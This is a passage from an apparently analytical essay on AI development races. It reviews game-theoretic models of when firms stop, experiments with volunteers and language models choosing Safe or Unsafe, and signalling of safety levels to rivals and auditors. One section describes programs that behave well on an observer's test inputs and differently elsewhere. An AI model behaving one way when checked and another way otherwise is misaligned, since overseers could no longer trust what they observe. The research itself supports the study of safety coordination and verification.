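If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, the race must end between two points. One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows how these points arise. The firms compete for market share, which depends on how far ahead or behind each firm is. When the firms are level and one takes a small step forward alone, its profits grow at a rate of 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from better technology and 0.5 from a larger share. The hazard is 0.2 × exp(0.4t), where t is the leading firm's capability.

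A small step forward raises all of a firm's future profits by a certain percentage, but it also risks losing them all. The firm should therefore continue as long as the percentage gain from the next step is greater than the probability of losing everything.

The upper point is where a firm would stop if it always believed that its rival had just stopped advancing. Such a firm expects its profits to grow at 0.8, so it stops when the hazard reaches 0.8, at a capability of 3.47. Until then it is too optimistic, because its rival keeps advancing, so the firm's share stays at one half and its profits grow at only 0.3.

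The lower point, 1.91, is where a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival never advanced from the start. It stops there because it soon has most of the market and little more to gain. The last firm to stop always goes at least this far, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from a firm's own progress. A firm with a rival close behind therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist.

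They prove the upper limit by working backwards from 3.47:

1. Suppose firm A has already stopped, at 3.47 or earlier. Firm B is now alone. Its profits would grow at a rate of 0.8 at most, while the hazard is 0.8 and rising, so B stops immediately.
2. Suppose both firms are still developing. If A stops, B sees this and is in the position just described, so B stops as well. A can therefore end the danger by stopping.
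3. If A continues instead, the best it can hope for is that B stays at 3.47. Even then, A would do better to stop. If B advances, A's profits are lower still. So A stops.

Each firm only needs to know that its rival will see it stop and respond in the rival's own interest. Neither has to promise anything or threaten to punish the other. The same argument works with more than two firms, since each one that stops leaves a smaller group facing the same choice.

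In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, both firms may race forever even if they see each other's progress immediately. An important difference between the models is whether firms can resume development after stopping. Fudenberg and Koh note that if they could do so in *Racing to Ruin*, its ceiling would no longer hold. Threats to resume could sustain a race beyond the ceiling or lead both firms to stop well below it.

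### Stopping below the ceiling

A visible stop has a different effect below the ceiling. If A stops at a capability of 2, for example, B's profits are still growing faster than the hazard, so B continues alone and takes some of A's market. Each firm would therefore rather the other stopped first. As a result, the firms either stop at different times, both below the ceiling, or reach it and stop together.

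In the market example, Fudenberg and Koh calculate an equilibrium in which one firm is supposed to stop first. That firm still waits until 3.47, and its rival stops at the same time. The firms stop at different times only if market share is considerably more sensitive to a lead.

By the time capability reaches the ceiling of 3.47, the chance that a disaster has already happened is 78 percent, compared with 44 percent at the monopolist's stopping point. If the firms could bind themselves to stop together, they would stop at about 1.01, where the hazard equals the 0.3 growth in profits that they get when both advance. The chance of disaster would then be 22 percent. So even with perfect observation, every equilibrium of this race is much riskier than the firms would like.

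The ceiling also depends on how much danger a lone developer creates. If it created half as much as two developers, it would be willing to go further, and the ceiling would rise from 3.47 to 5.20. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that in such cases a firm that stops first may embolden its rival by making it safer for the rival to continue.

If the danger persisted after both firms stopped, the ceiling in this example would disappear altogether. A firm that stops would still face the current hazard, so the cost of another step would come only from the increase in hazard. Fudenberg and Koh show that level firms then compare the growth in profits with

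(rate at which the hazard rises) / (r + current hazard),

where r is the discount rate. In the market example this ratio never exceeds 0.4, which is well below 0.8. Adding a constant amount of danger at every level would lower the ratio and so make firms race for longer, because they would have less of a future to protect.

### News that arrives late

To study delay, Fudenberg and Koh assume that news of a stop arrives randomly at rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. Until the news arrives, a firm can't tell whether its rival is still racing. It then learns that the rival has stopped, but not when.

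Their numerical example uses the profit formula from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, with α = 0.5 for a firm's own capability and β = 0.25 for its rival's. The discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is always 1. Since the hazard exceeds α from the start, the ceiling is at zero. If news were immediate, both firms would stop at once in every equilibrium, and there would be no disaster.

Per unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 1/r, or 10, to each firm. Racing forever is worth 1.18. Stopping while the rival races on and never finds out is worth only 0.74, because the danger continues and the rival takes more and more of the firm's profits. If the rival stops when it finds out, stopping first is worth

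0.74 + 9.26 × ω/(ω + 1.35).

The threshold rate at which news arrives is 1.18 when ω is 1/15, and in general it is rα/(λ − α + β), where λ is the hazard. If news arrives more slowly than this, racing until disaster is an equilibrium, since neither firm gains by stopping first. Both firms stopping immediately is also an equilibrium, so the worst outcome is possible but not inevitable. If news arrives faster than the threshold, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, unless a disaster comes first.

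At a rate of 1/15, news takes 15 units of time to arrive on average, while a disaster takes one, so the rival has only a 1 in 16 chance of hearing the news before a disaster. The firm takes that chance because a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as a race. If the discount rate were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the future would matter less, and news would have to arrive five times as fast.

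With faster news, each firm is willing to stop first but would prefer to stop second, like the second developer in a one-shot race with visible safety. At ω = 10, the first to stop gets 8.90, while a firm that races on until it hears that its rival has stopped gets 9.53. Each may therefore hold out for a while, hoping the other gives in, which economists call a war of attrition.

The firms don't hold out for long if news of a stop travels fast. The advantage of stopping second is roughly 7.5/ω, because it comes only from the progress a firm makes before it hears that its rival has stopped. Each firm loses about 7.5 per unit of time while both continue. Such a small gain doesn't justify a long wait, so the expected wait shrinks in proportion to 1/ω.

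Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that, in every equilibrium, the race's expected overshoot of the ceiling is at most of order 1/ω. The theorem requires that a rival's progress keep hurting a firm's profits however advanced the technology becomes, that the hazard and that harm both stay below some limit, and that news arrive faster than a certain rate. In the numerical example, that rate is about 18, and the theorem limits the expected overshoot to 0.18 at ω = 100 and 0.015 at ω = 1,000. The theorem doesn't cover the market example, where the hazard grows without limit.

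Delay in finding out what a rival has done hinders restraint here, as it hinders pacing. But a firm that has stopped wants its rival to find out immediately, whereas a firm that secretly breaks an agreement to pace wants to hide it for as long as possible. The firm that has stopped loses profits and remains in danger until its rival stops too, so it has every reason to cooperate with an inspector.

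### Rivals who might never stop

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival will stop on learning that the firm itself has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh now suppose that each firm is rational with probability p, and otherwise never stops, whatever it sees. They call a firm that never stops "crazy", though it could also represent a firm that thinks the danger is imaginary. Trust is the odds that a rival is rational, p/(1 − p).

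Two rational firms can now end the race in two ways. They can both stop at the start, each relying on the other to do the same, or one can stop first and the other can follow once it learns that the first has stopped.

Stopping together requires each firm to stop without proof that its rival has done so. The alternative is to keep racing until proof arrives. If the rival is rational and has stopped, waiting for proof is worth

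10 × (ω + 0.1)/(ω + 0.6),

which is less than the 10 the firm would get by stopping at once. But if the rival never stops, waiting saves the firm from stopping alone, and gives it 1.18 instead of 0.74, a gain of about 0.44. As long as ω is at least 0.25, stopping together is an equilibrium if

odds × (10 − payoff from waiting for proof) ≥ 0.44.

When news arrives more slowly, the firm's best alternative is to delay briefly instead of waiting for proof, and the speed of news does not affect whether stopping together is an equilibrium.

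Stopping first is a gamble on the rival being rational and hearing the news in time. If the rival would otherwise race on, the gamble is worthwhile when

odds × (payoff from stopping first against a rational rival − 1.18) ≥ 0.44.

At ω = 0.5, these conditions divide trust into three regions:

- **Low trust.** If each firm thinks there is less than a 9 percent chance that its rival is rational, no firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
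- **Intermediate trust.** Between 9 and 17 percent, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop together at once, and another in which nobody ever stops.
- **High trust.** Above 17 percent, a rational firm would rather stop first than race forever, so racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Two rational firms may still both hold out forever with some probability, but this is at most the square of (threshold odds / actual odds). Doubling the odds cuts the limit to a quarter.

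### Why faster news can do harm

The speed of news affects the two conditions in opposite ways. Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But a firm also loses less by waiting for proof, because it won't have to race alone for long if its rival has stopped. If both firms wait, neither stops, so neither ever gets proof.

Suppose each firm puts the odds that its rival is rational at 0.09, or about an 8 percent chance. The first two payoffs below assume a rational rival stops at once, and the next two assume it stops only after hearing that the other firm has stopped.

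| Rate of news (ω) | Stop at once | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 | Rational firms stop together, or nobody stops |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 | Nobody stops |
| 3 | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.27 | 1.18 | One rational firm can stop first and the other follow |

At a rate of 0.3, proof takes so long that a firm does better to stop without it. At a rate of 1, waiting for proof is better, but stopping first still isn't worth the risk, so faster news removes the only equilibrium in which anyone stopped. At a rate of 3, stopping first is worthwhile. The harmful range is about 0.43 to 1.79.

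Fudenberg and Koh describe the faster rates as restoring early stopping, but it takes a different form. When news arrives at a rate of 0.3, two rational firms that stop together face no danger. At a rate of 3, one firm stops immediately while the other continues until it hears, with a 25 percent chance that disaster happens first. The firms would have been safer with news ten times slower, provided they had coordinated on stopping together.

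At this level of trust, even a rate of 3 doesn't guarantee that two rational firms will stop. If they don't agree on which should go first, both may hold out, and the formula guarantees only that the chance of this lasting forever is at most 66 percent. If news arrived immediately, the limit would be 30 percent.

Faster news of a decision to stop can therefore raise or lower the risk. Such news ought to encourage restraint, since a rival can see the decision and respond, so this is a counterexample to the claim that making restraint more visible always helps.

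### How much distrust this takes

If two firms planned to stop together and each were certain that the other was rational, neither would gain by waiting for proof. Each would know that the other had stopped, so continuing would only prolong the danger. The harm comes from combining faster news with serious doubt about the rival.

In the numerical example, faster news can move the firms from intermediate to low trust only if each puts the chance that its rival is rational between about 7 and 12 percent. If those beliefs are accurate, both firms are rational in at most 1.4 percent of races, and disaster is certain in all the others. The speed of news can therefore change the overall risk by little more than one percentage point.

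Less patient firms are vulnerable at higher levels of trust. With a discount rate of 0.5 and everything else the same, the range is about 22 to 36 percent. Suppose each firm has a 30 percent chance of being rational, so that both are rational in 9 percent of races. The overall risk of disaster is then 91 percent if ω is below 0.875 and rational firms stop together, 100 percent if ω is between 0.875 and 2, and 94 percent if ω is just above 2 and the firms agree on who stops first.

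In this model, faster detection is a serious problem only for firms that already distrust each other. When trust is higher, very fast detection still gives firms a reason to wait for proof that others have stopped, but it also makes stopping first worthwhile. With the original discount rate and an 80 percent chance that each firm is rational, stopping together ceases to be an equilibrium only when ω exceeds about 45. If one rational firm stops first at that point, the chance of a disaster before another rational firm follows is only about 2 percent.

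Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms learn about each other equally fast, but the two effects depend on different flows of information. If both firms know that A will be the first to stop, A's incentive to stop depends on how quickly B learns that A has stopped, not on how quickly A would learn the same about B. An inspector with limited resources could therefore concentrate on verifying that A has stopped.

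Uneven disclosure can also be better in another kind of race. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, study firms that compete to be first to invest in a risky project, each with its own evidence about the project's value. They find that welfare is highest when the firms differ most in how likely their evidence is to become public, and that policies promoting disclosure uniformly may backfire. The reason is different, because these firms reveal evidence about a project rather than their own restraint, but in both models it matters whose information becomes public.

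## How people and language models respond to a rival's visible safety choices

In the one-shot race with visible safety, the risk falls because a developer that sees a careful rival usually does best to be more careful itself. Real players may exploit a careful rival, copy it or ignore it. Two studies had paid volunteers and language models play a simple AI race in which all players see what their rival just did. The volunteers tended to be careful when their rival was, while the language models' responses varied widely. Neither study shows whether hiding the choices would have made the race more dangerous.

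### Copying a rival in an evolutionary model

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the race that both studies build on. Its model uses evolutionary game theory to predict which strategies will spread through a population. Players tend to copy others who earn more rather than work out best responses.

Players race in pairs, choosing Safe or Unsafe in each round. Safe costs 1, while Unsafe makes a player 1.5 times as fast. Each round, they split a benefit of 4 in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a prize. A player that always chooses Unsafe risks a setback that wipes out its earnings.

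Han and colleagues compare three strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe are fixed, while a Conditionally Safe player starts with Safe and then copies its rival's last choice. Only the Conditionally Safe player needs to see what the rival does, so comparing this strategy with Always Safe gives a rough idea of what visible choices can achieve.

In a short race for a large prize, responding to a rival's visible safety choices achieves nothing, because by the time a conditional player reacts to an Unsafe rival, the rival is ahead and stays ahead to the finish. Both safe strategies tend to displace Always Unsafe only if the chance of a setback is above 78 percent, but two safe players earn more than two unsafe ones whenever it is above 33 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, players end up choosing Unsafe although they would all do better choosing Safe.

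In a very long race, earnings from each round matter more than the prize, and an Unsafe player can take advantage of a conditional rival only once. Under the formulas, the threshold is then 64 percent for Always Safe and 25 percent for Conditionally Safe.

The 25 percent figure is probably too low. Han and colleagues define the chance of a setback as rising with a player's share of Unsafe choices, but their payoff table omits this risk for conditional players, even after they switch to Unsafe. If conditional players bore the risk too, their threshold would be 50 percent. Seeing the rival's choices would still help, but much less.

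Han and colleagues also consider a shared setback, in which an Unsafe player's accident wipes out a safe rival's earnings as well. In a long race, this raises the threshold from 64 to 74 percent for Always Safe and, by their payoff table, from 25 to 50 percent for Conditionally Safe. Safe players lose earnings to their rivals' accidents, so they look less successful and fewer players copy them.

Larger groups are more dangerous too. With five players, a conditional player chooses Safe only if everyone chose Safe in the previous round. The threshold in a short race rises from 78 to 94 percent, because a single Unsafe player is enough to beat all the Safe ones.

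The outcome also depends on whether anyone outside the race can see unsafe conduct. If customers detect it half the time and refuse to buy the product in that round, Always Safe spreads in a long race no matter how small the chance of a setback is, because a safe player takes the whole market whenever customers catch its rival. A conditional player benefits less, since customers may catch it too once it has copied an Unsafe choice.

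### A race between volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and Han describe how volunteers played a version of this race online. Each ran an imaginary company and competed against another volunteer chosen at random.

Choosing Safe moved a company forward 1 step, and choosing Unsafe moved it 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in the round: 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies shared the prize.

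Only a company that won or tied for first place could suffer a setback, which wiped out all its points from the race. The chance of a setback was the company's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in half its rounds faced a 30 percent chance of a setback.

Two companies that always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. If both always chose Unsafe, they could expect about 61 points each in the 10 percent group, 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group. Yet from the second round onward, volunteers chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in the other two.

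The experimenters registered their main predictions before collecting any data. They expected volunteers to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a volunteer's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often that volunteer chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The experimenters added the 10 percent group later.

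The clearest unpredicted pattern was that volunteers were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. This is weaker evidence than a predicted result, because a search through many possible patterns can turn up some by chance. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 volunteers. For volunteers who had just chosen Safe and were about level with their rival, the coefficient on the rival's last choice is 0.640, or 0.607 after adjusting for the volunteer's own first choice.

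A coefficient of 0.640 means that the odds of a volunteer choosing Unsafe were 1.9 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. A volunteer with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after seeing Safe would have a 65 percent chance after seeing Unsafe. Since there were only two options, volunteers were also more likely to choose Safe after seeing Safe.

The pattern is weaker in the preregistered type of regression, which allows some pairs to be less careful than others throughout the race. The coefficient falls to 0.282 and narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.057). It is hard to tell which estimate is more accurate. The larger one could be inflated, because a volunteer who often chooses Unsafe may provoke the rival into doing the same, so the rival's last choice partly reflects the volunteer's own habits. But the pairs were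 random, so members of a pair could come to resemble each other only by reacting to each other, and adjusting for differences between pairs may remove part of the effect.

Second-round choices alone could give a cleaner estimate of how volunteers respond to a rival's safety choices. Both players made their first choice knowing nothing about each other, so the rival's first choice could not have been a reaction to the volunteer's. The published regressions combine the second round with all later rounds.

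The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is also mixed. When both players had just chosen Safe, volunteers who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. The coefficient for each step of lead is −0.296 (p = 0.048) with the adjustment for the first choice and −0.238 (p = 0.113) without it. But when volunteers had just chosen Unsafe and their rival Safe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again (the coefficients add up to about +0.17).

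### What the volunteers could see

After each round, volunteers saw their rival's last choice, points, risk of a setback and progress. Progress alone would have revealed how careful the rival had been. For example, a company that has taken 12 steps after ten rounds must have chosen Unsafe exactly four times.

The volunteer who is behind has therefore been more careful so far, and unless the race is tied, the less careful company wins. A volunteer who chooses Unsafe after falling behind may be afraid of losing or may be reacting to the rival's shortcuts. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because progress and past safety choices are the same information in this race.

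All three groups saw their rival's choices, and their instructions differed only in the maximum risk. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to choices they can see, but not the effect of making those choices visible.

Suppose volunteers choose Unsafe 50 percent of the time after seeing Safe and 65 percent of the time after seeing Unsafe. Over a long race, they would settle at about 59 percent Unsafe. With these same responses, visibility would make them less careful if they would choose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when they couldn't see each other's choices, but more careful if they would choose it 70 percent of the time.

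Copying makes rivals more alike but not necessarily safer. If two players always copy each other's last choice, and one starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe, they swap choices every round. A single Unsafe choice at the start therefore leads each player to choose Unsafe half the time for the rest of the race.

Visible choices might still help if people choose Safe because they expect their rival to copy them. Measuring this would require a group whose choices stayed hidden. The experimenters suggest that better transparency and monitoring could reduce the pressure to match a rival's shortcuts. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it, and they recommend studying both in future work.

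The risk in the experiment was also private, because a setback took points only from the winner. The volunteers therefore lacked one reason for matching a rival's caution that developers have in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where losing to a careful rival is less bad than losing to a careless one.

Private risk also protected the loser of a race from setbacks. The experimenters compare the three strategies from the 2019 model with a fourth, which starts with Unsafe and then copies. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, Conditionally Safe is the only one that forms an equilibrium with itself. A Conditionally Safe player who meets an Unsafe rival stays half a step behind for the whole race and never faces a setback. If the risk were shared, falling behind would not protect that player.

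The experimenters also fitted an evolutionary model to the volunteers' choices. It fits best when earnings have little influence on whether players copy each other. A player considering whether to copy someone who earns 50 points more has a 62 percent chance of doing so, compared with 50 percent if their earnings were equal. When earnings have much more influence, the model predicts Unsafe rates of about 99, 98 and 2 percent at the three levels of risk, far from the volunteers' rates. The model therefore adds little to the evidence from the regressions.

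### Language models in the same race

For *Humans Are More Diverse*, a team that included both experimenters had seven language models play the race against copies of themselves. The models played at all three levels of risk, and from the second round on, their prompts showed the rival's previous choice.

The team then trained a separate statistical predictor on each model's choices and another on the volunteers' choices. Each predictor used five inputs: the player's last choice, the rival's last choice, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round number. The last column below shows how much each predictor relied on the rival's last choice, as a share of its total reliance on all five inputs.

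| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Reliance on the rival's last choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| Volunteers | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73% to 83% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as the volunteers did, but its rival's last choice barely helped predict the model's next one. Two players can therefore be equally careful on average even if only one of them responds to its rival.

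The last column measures how much the predictor used the rival's last choice, not whether the player copied that choice or did the opposite. A high figure therefore doesn't establish that a player responds to a rival's caution by being cautious. The predictor for the volunteers also had an accuracy of 54 percent, barely better than the 50 percent that guessing would give.

Claude Opus 5 shows how the figure can mislead. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Its rival was a copy that did the same, so the rival's last choice revealed the risk level they were playing at. The team therefore doesn't interpret the 43 percent as a response to the rival.

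Of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 most resembles the volunteers, and its predictor was 92 percent accurate on the same measure. But it too played only against copies of itself, which may make similar choices without reacting to each other. Pairing it with a different model, or with a program that chooses Safe or Unsafe at random, would better test whether it reacts to its rival.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The team gave a detailed comprehension test to an eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Because this model is small and older, its mistakes don't show that the other seven were confused, but their choices between Safe and Unsafe don't show that they understood the race either.

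When prompts described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the models' rate of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. But among the human volunteers, appetite for risk had almost no relation to how often they chose Unsafe. A language model's response to a careful rival may therefore depend heavily on its operator's instructions.

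Adding rivals had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time in races of three, 27 percent in races of four and 22 percent in races of five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83 and 87 percent. The payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players, so these figures don't isolate the effect of competition.

### Programs that read each other's code

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) varies how much players can see. The players are computer programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Before choosing, a program may receive the other program's full code, no information about it, or a set of probabilities for the different programs it could be facing.

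A program that can read the other program's full code can be written to cooperate only if it finds a proof, within a set length limit, that the other will cooperate with it. If the limit is large enough, two such programs cooperate, and neither player could gain by submitting a different program. In the simulations, greater transparency increased how much cooperation equilibria could sustain. It also increased cooperation when more successful programs became more common over time.

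Duclaux and colleagues also prove a limit on transparency. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its opponent but behaves differently, the outcomes of pure-strategy equilibria are the same as if neither program could observe the other, so both defect. In their example, an opponent can observe a program only on a set of test inputs, so the program can behave well on those inputs and differently on all others.

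This setting is very different from an AI race because the programs don't differ in capability, don't compete on speed and can't cause a shared disaster. They also reveal a rule for responding to others, while a developer that publishes its safety level reveals a single choice. The nearest equivalent to such a rule would be a binding policy that made one company's precautions depend on another's. Even with full transparency, mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more information always makes more outcomes sustainable.

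### An experiment to separate the two effects

An experiment could measure the effect of each kind of information by hiding or showing capability and safety separately, which gives four groups. The players would have to share the risk, so that both lose everything if the winner's technology causes an accident.

Armstrong and colleagues' basic race would be a suitable game, with enmity (e) and maximum capability (μ) both set to 0.5. The winner would get 100 points and the loser 50, unless the winner's technology failed.

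In every group, a coin toss would decide which player chose first. The second player would see the first player's safety level only in the groups where safety was visible. Having players choose one after the other in all four groups would prevent the experimenters from mistaking an effect of timing for an effect of information. In the groups where capability was hidden, players wouldn't know even their own capability, so a visible safety level couldn't reveal it.

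The earlier equilibrium calculations predict these disaster risks:

| | Safety hidden | Safety visible |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities hidden | 50% | 6% |
| Capabilities public | 67% | 10% |

The 10 percent figure averages the cases in which the stronger player chooses first and those in which the weaker player does. According to these predictions, showing capability raises the risk by 17 points if safety is hidden but by only 4 if it is visible.

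People could easily depart from these predictions. If capabilities are hidden and the first player takes full precautions, a second player who badly wanted to win might choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of the best response of about 0.91. The second player would then win 98 percent of races, and the disaster risk would rise to 39 percent. If first players expected this, they might take fewer precautions, and the benefit of showing safety could disappear.

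The experimenters should compare the winners' safety levels instead of counting disasters, because a winner's safety level gives the exact chance of disaster in that race, whereas chance affects whether a disaster actually happens. If winners' safety levels had a standard deviation of 0.3, about 140 pairs per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between two groups. Volunteers should also play several races against new rivals, because few people are likely to find their best response on the first attempt.

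Another version could let the same two players race for many rounds and respond to each other. How far each choice moves a player forward would have to depend partly on chance. Otherwise, as in the experiment with volunteers, anyone who saw a rival's progress could work out its safety choices, and the group that was supposed to know only the rival's capability would know both.

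## Whether safety can be revealed without revealing capability

The proposed experiment separates information about safety from information about capability by hiding each player's capability even from that player. Real developers know something about their own capability and consider it when choosing their precautions, so a rival that sees the precautions can infer something about the capability.

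### Reading capability from safety

Armstrong and colleagues show that when two developers each know only their own capability, each chooses, in equilibrium, a safety level equal to its capability divided by 1 + e. With e = 0.5, a rival that sees a safety level of 0.4 can conclude that the developer's capability is 0.6.

To infer a developer's capability from its safety level, the rival has to know the other conditions of the race, such as the enmity and the number of developers. The same safety level would imply a capability of 0.8 if enmity were 1, and 1.2 if enmity were 0.5 but five developers were competing. Full precautions reveal less, because every developer with a capability of at least 1 + e chooses them.

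A rival that can test the finished technology can work out a developer's capability from its safety level without the equilibrium formula. A developer's score, or performance, is its capability minus its safety level, so any two of the three numbers give the third. If a developer scores 0.2 and proves that its safety level is 0.4, it also proves that its capability is 0.6. If it had taken no precautions, the same score would mean a capability of only 0.2.

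Caution can therefore look like a sign of capability. Rivals can reason in a similar way about real companies, although nobody can literally subtract a company's precautions from its capability. If a company spends six months testing a model and still releases it at the same time as its competitors, it probably had its model well before they had theirs.

Some measures of safety reveal less about capability than others. In Gan's model, a lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. If it publishes that 5 percent goes to safety, rivals learn only that capability research gets at most 95 percent. If it also publishes that its safety research uses 1,000 chips, they can work out that it has 20,000 in total. A rival that understands the lab's incentives can sometimes infer the capability share from the safety percentage alone. Under Gan's 25 percent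 safety rule, for example, labs put all the rest into capability research, so the safety share reveals the capability share exactly.

### Choosing precautions for an audience

A developer has a reason to change its safety level if it knows its rival will read that level. Suppose that e = 0.5, developer A shows its safety level first, and developer B assumes A is still following the old rule.

If A has a capability of 0.45, the rule gives a safety level of 0.30 and a score of 0.15. A rival, B, with a capability of 0.40 works out A's score from its safety level and wins with a safety level just under 0.25. But if A shows a safety level of 0.29 instead, B takes it for a slightly weaker developer and aims to beat a score of 0.145. A's actual score is 0.16, so A wins, raising its payoff from about 0.125 to 0.29.

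Another developer might prefer to look stronger. If A's capability is 0.30, the rule gives a safety level of 0.20, and a rival B with capability 0.25 will overtake it. If A instead shows a safety level of 0.30, B infers that A's capability is 0.45. B then believes it would have to cut its own safety below 0.10 to win, so it concedes, and A wins with more precautions than it would otherwise have taken. If B's capability is 0.35, the same bluff fails and makes the race more dangerous, because B wins with a safety level just under 0.20 instead of just under 0.25.

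The old equilibrium no longer holds once safety is visible, because B would eventually notice that A had stopped following the rule. At least one much safer equilibrium can replace it. With e and μ both at 0.5, if A takes full precautions however capable it is, B learns nothing about A's capability from A's safety level. B's best response is a safety level of 0.75 plus half its own capability. The average disaster risk is then 8.3 percent, compared with 77.8 percent when both safety levels are hidden.

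Even the weakest A gets a payoff of 0.44 in this equilibrium. Whether it would do better with fewer precautions depends on what B would infer from them. If B would take any shortcut as a sign that A has the highest possible capability, A could get at most 0.40 by taking one. Caution no longer signals high capability here, because every possible A is equally cautious and only a shortcut would change B's beliefs about A's capability.

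The same beliefs support a less safe equilibrium in which every A chooses 0.9 and the disaster risk is 16 percent. At higher enmity, universal full precautions may not be an equilibrium under any beliefs. When e = 0.9, an A with capability 0.45 that takes full precautions always loses to B and gets about 0.08. If it chooses 0.25 instead, its score is 0.20, which two fifths of rivals couldn't reach even with no precautions. A then gets at least 0.10, whatever B concludes from that choice.

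No published model seems to solve this race for all levels of enmity, so the overall effect of visible safety when capabilities are private remains open. In the nearest signalling model of AI competition, *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a state tries to show that it would not use a decisive advantage from powerful AI to violate another state's sovereignty. The appendix adapts a model by the political scientist James Fearon in which a defender signals its willingness to fight. The result doesn't carry over to this race because the other state is uncertain about the first state's intentions rather than its capability.

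In *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information*, Gal-Or (1987) studies a similar problem in which firms choose how much to produce and the leader knows more about demand than the follower. The leader produces less than it otherwise would to make demand look weak, but the follower still works out what the leader knows. For a wide range of parameter values, the follower ends up better off than the leader. A developer might likewise distort its precautions to its own disadvantage without misleading its rivals. We can't infer from Gal-Or's model whether the developer would take more precautions or fewer, because production levels and safety levels affect rivals differently.

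Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, treats everything a company visibly does or fails to do as a possible signal. An ethics statement takes little effort and is easy to fake, so observers learn little from it alone. They may learn more from a company's agreement to an independent audit, but Rosenstock warns that a signal can lose its meaning once companies know how they benefit from sending it. In the race, for example, a safety level of 0.30 indicates a capability of 0.45 only until developers start choosing their safety level to influence what others infer from it.

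### Errors in a published safety level

An inaccurate safety report could cause problems even if nobody had a capability to hide. An example is the earlier race in which neither developer knows any capability, with e = μ = 0.5. To keep the calculation short, A can choose only between safety levels of 1 and 0.75, and B can choose only between 0.91 and 0.70, its best responses to those levels. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

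| | B chooses 0.91 | B chooses 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses 1 | 0.64, 0.77 | 0.40, 0.68 |
| A chooses 0.75 | 0.68, 0.50 | 0.51, 0.57 |

A earns more from 0.75 whatever B does. If B can't see A's choice, A therefore chooses 0.75, B chooses 0.70, and the disaster risk is 28 percent. If B sees the choice perfectly, A takes full precautions and the risk falls to 6 percent.

Now suppose B relies on an auditor who reports the wrong level one time in ten. Bagwell's argument applies because if B were certain that A takes full precautions, B would dismiss any report of 0.75 as a mistake. The only equilibrium in which neither developer randomises is the one with a 28 percent risk, which is the same outcome as without an auditor.

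van Damme and Hurkens' reply applies too. In another equilibrium, A takes full precautions 88 percent of the time. B chooses 0.91 whenever the auditor reports full precautions, and 65 percent of the time when the auditor reports 0.75. The disaster risk is about 9 percent. If the auditor is wrong only one time in a hundred, A takes full precautions 99 percent of the time and the risk is 6.4 percent. An imperfect audit can therefore keep most of the benefit, provided the developers don't settle on the equilibrium in which B ignores it.

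In an experiment, most people learned not to ignore such reports. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students play a game with the same structure, in which a leader gained by committing to one of two moves and the follower received a report of the leader's choice. When 1 percent of reports were wrong, the number of leaders who committed rose from 13 out of 20 in the first round to 19 in the fifth. When 10 percent were wrong, it rose from 7 to 14, and in a separate ten-round session, 9 of the 11 leaders committed in the last round. Followers who were told that the leader had committed acted against the report in only 16 of 212 cases.

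The leaders' commitment in this experiment hurt the followers, whereas visible caution in the race benefits both developers. B may therefore be even more willing than the students to act on a report. But the students received a clear report of one of two moves and learned the truth after every round. An AI developer may never find out whether a report on its rival's safety was accurate.

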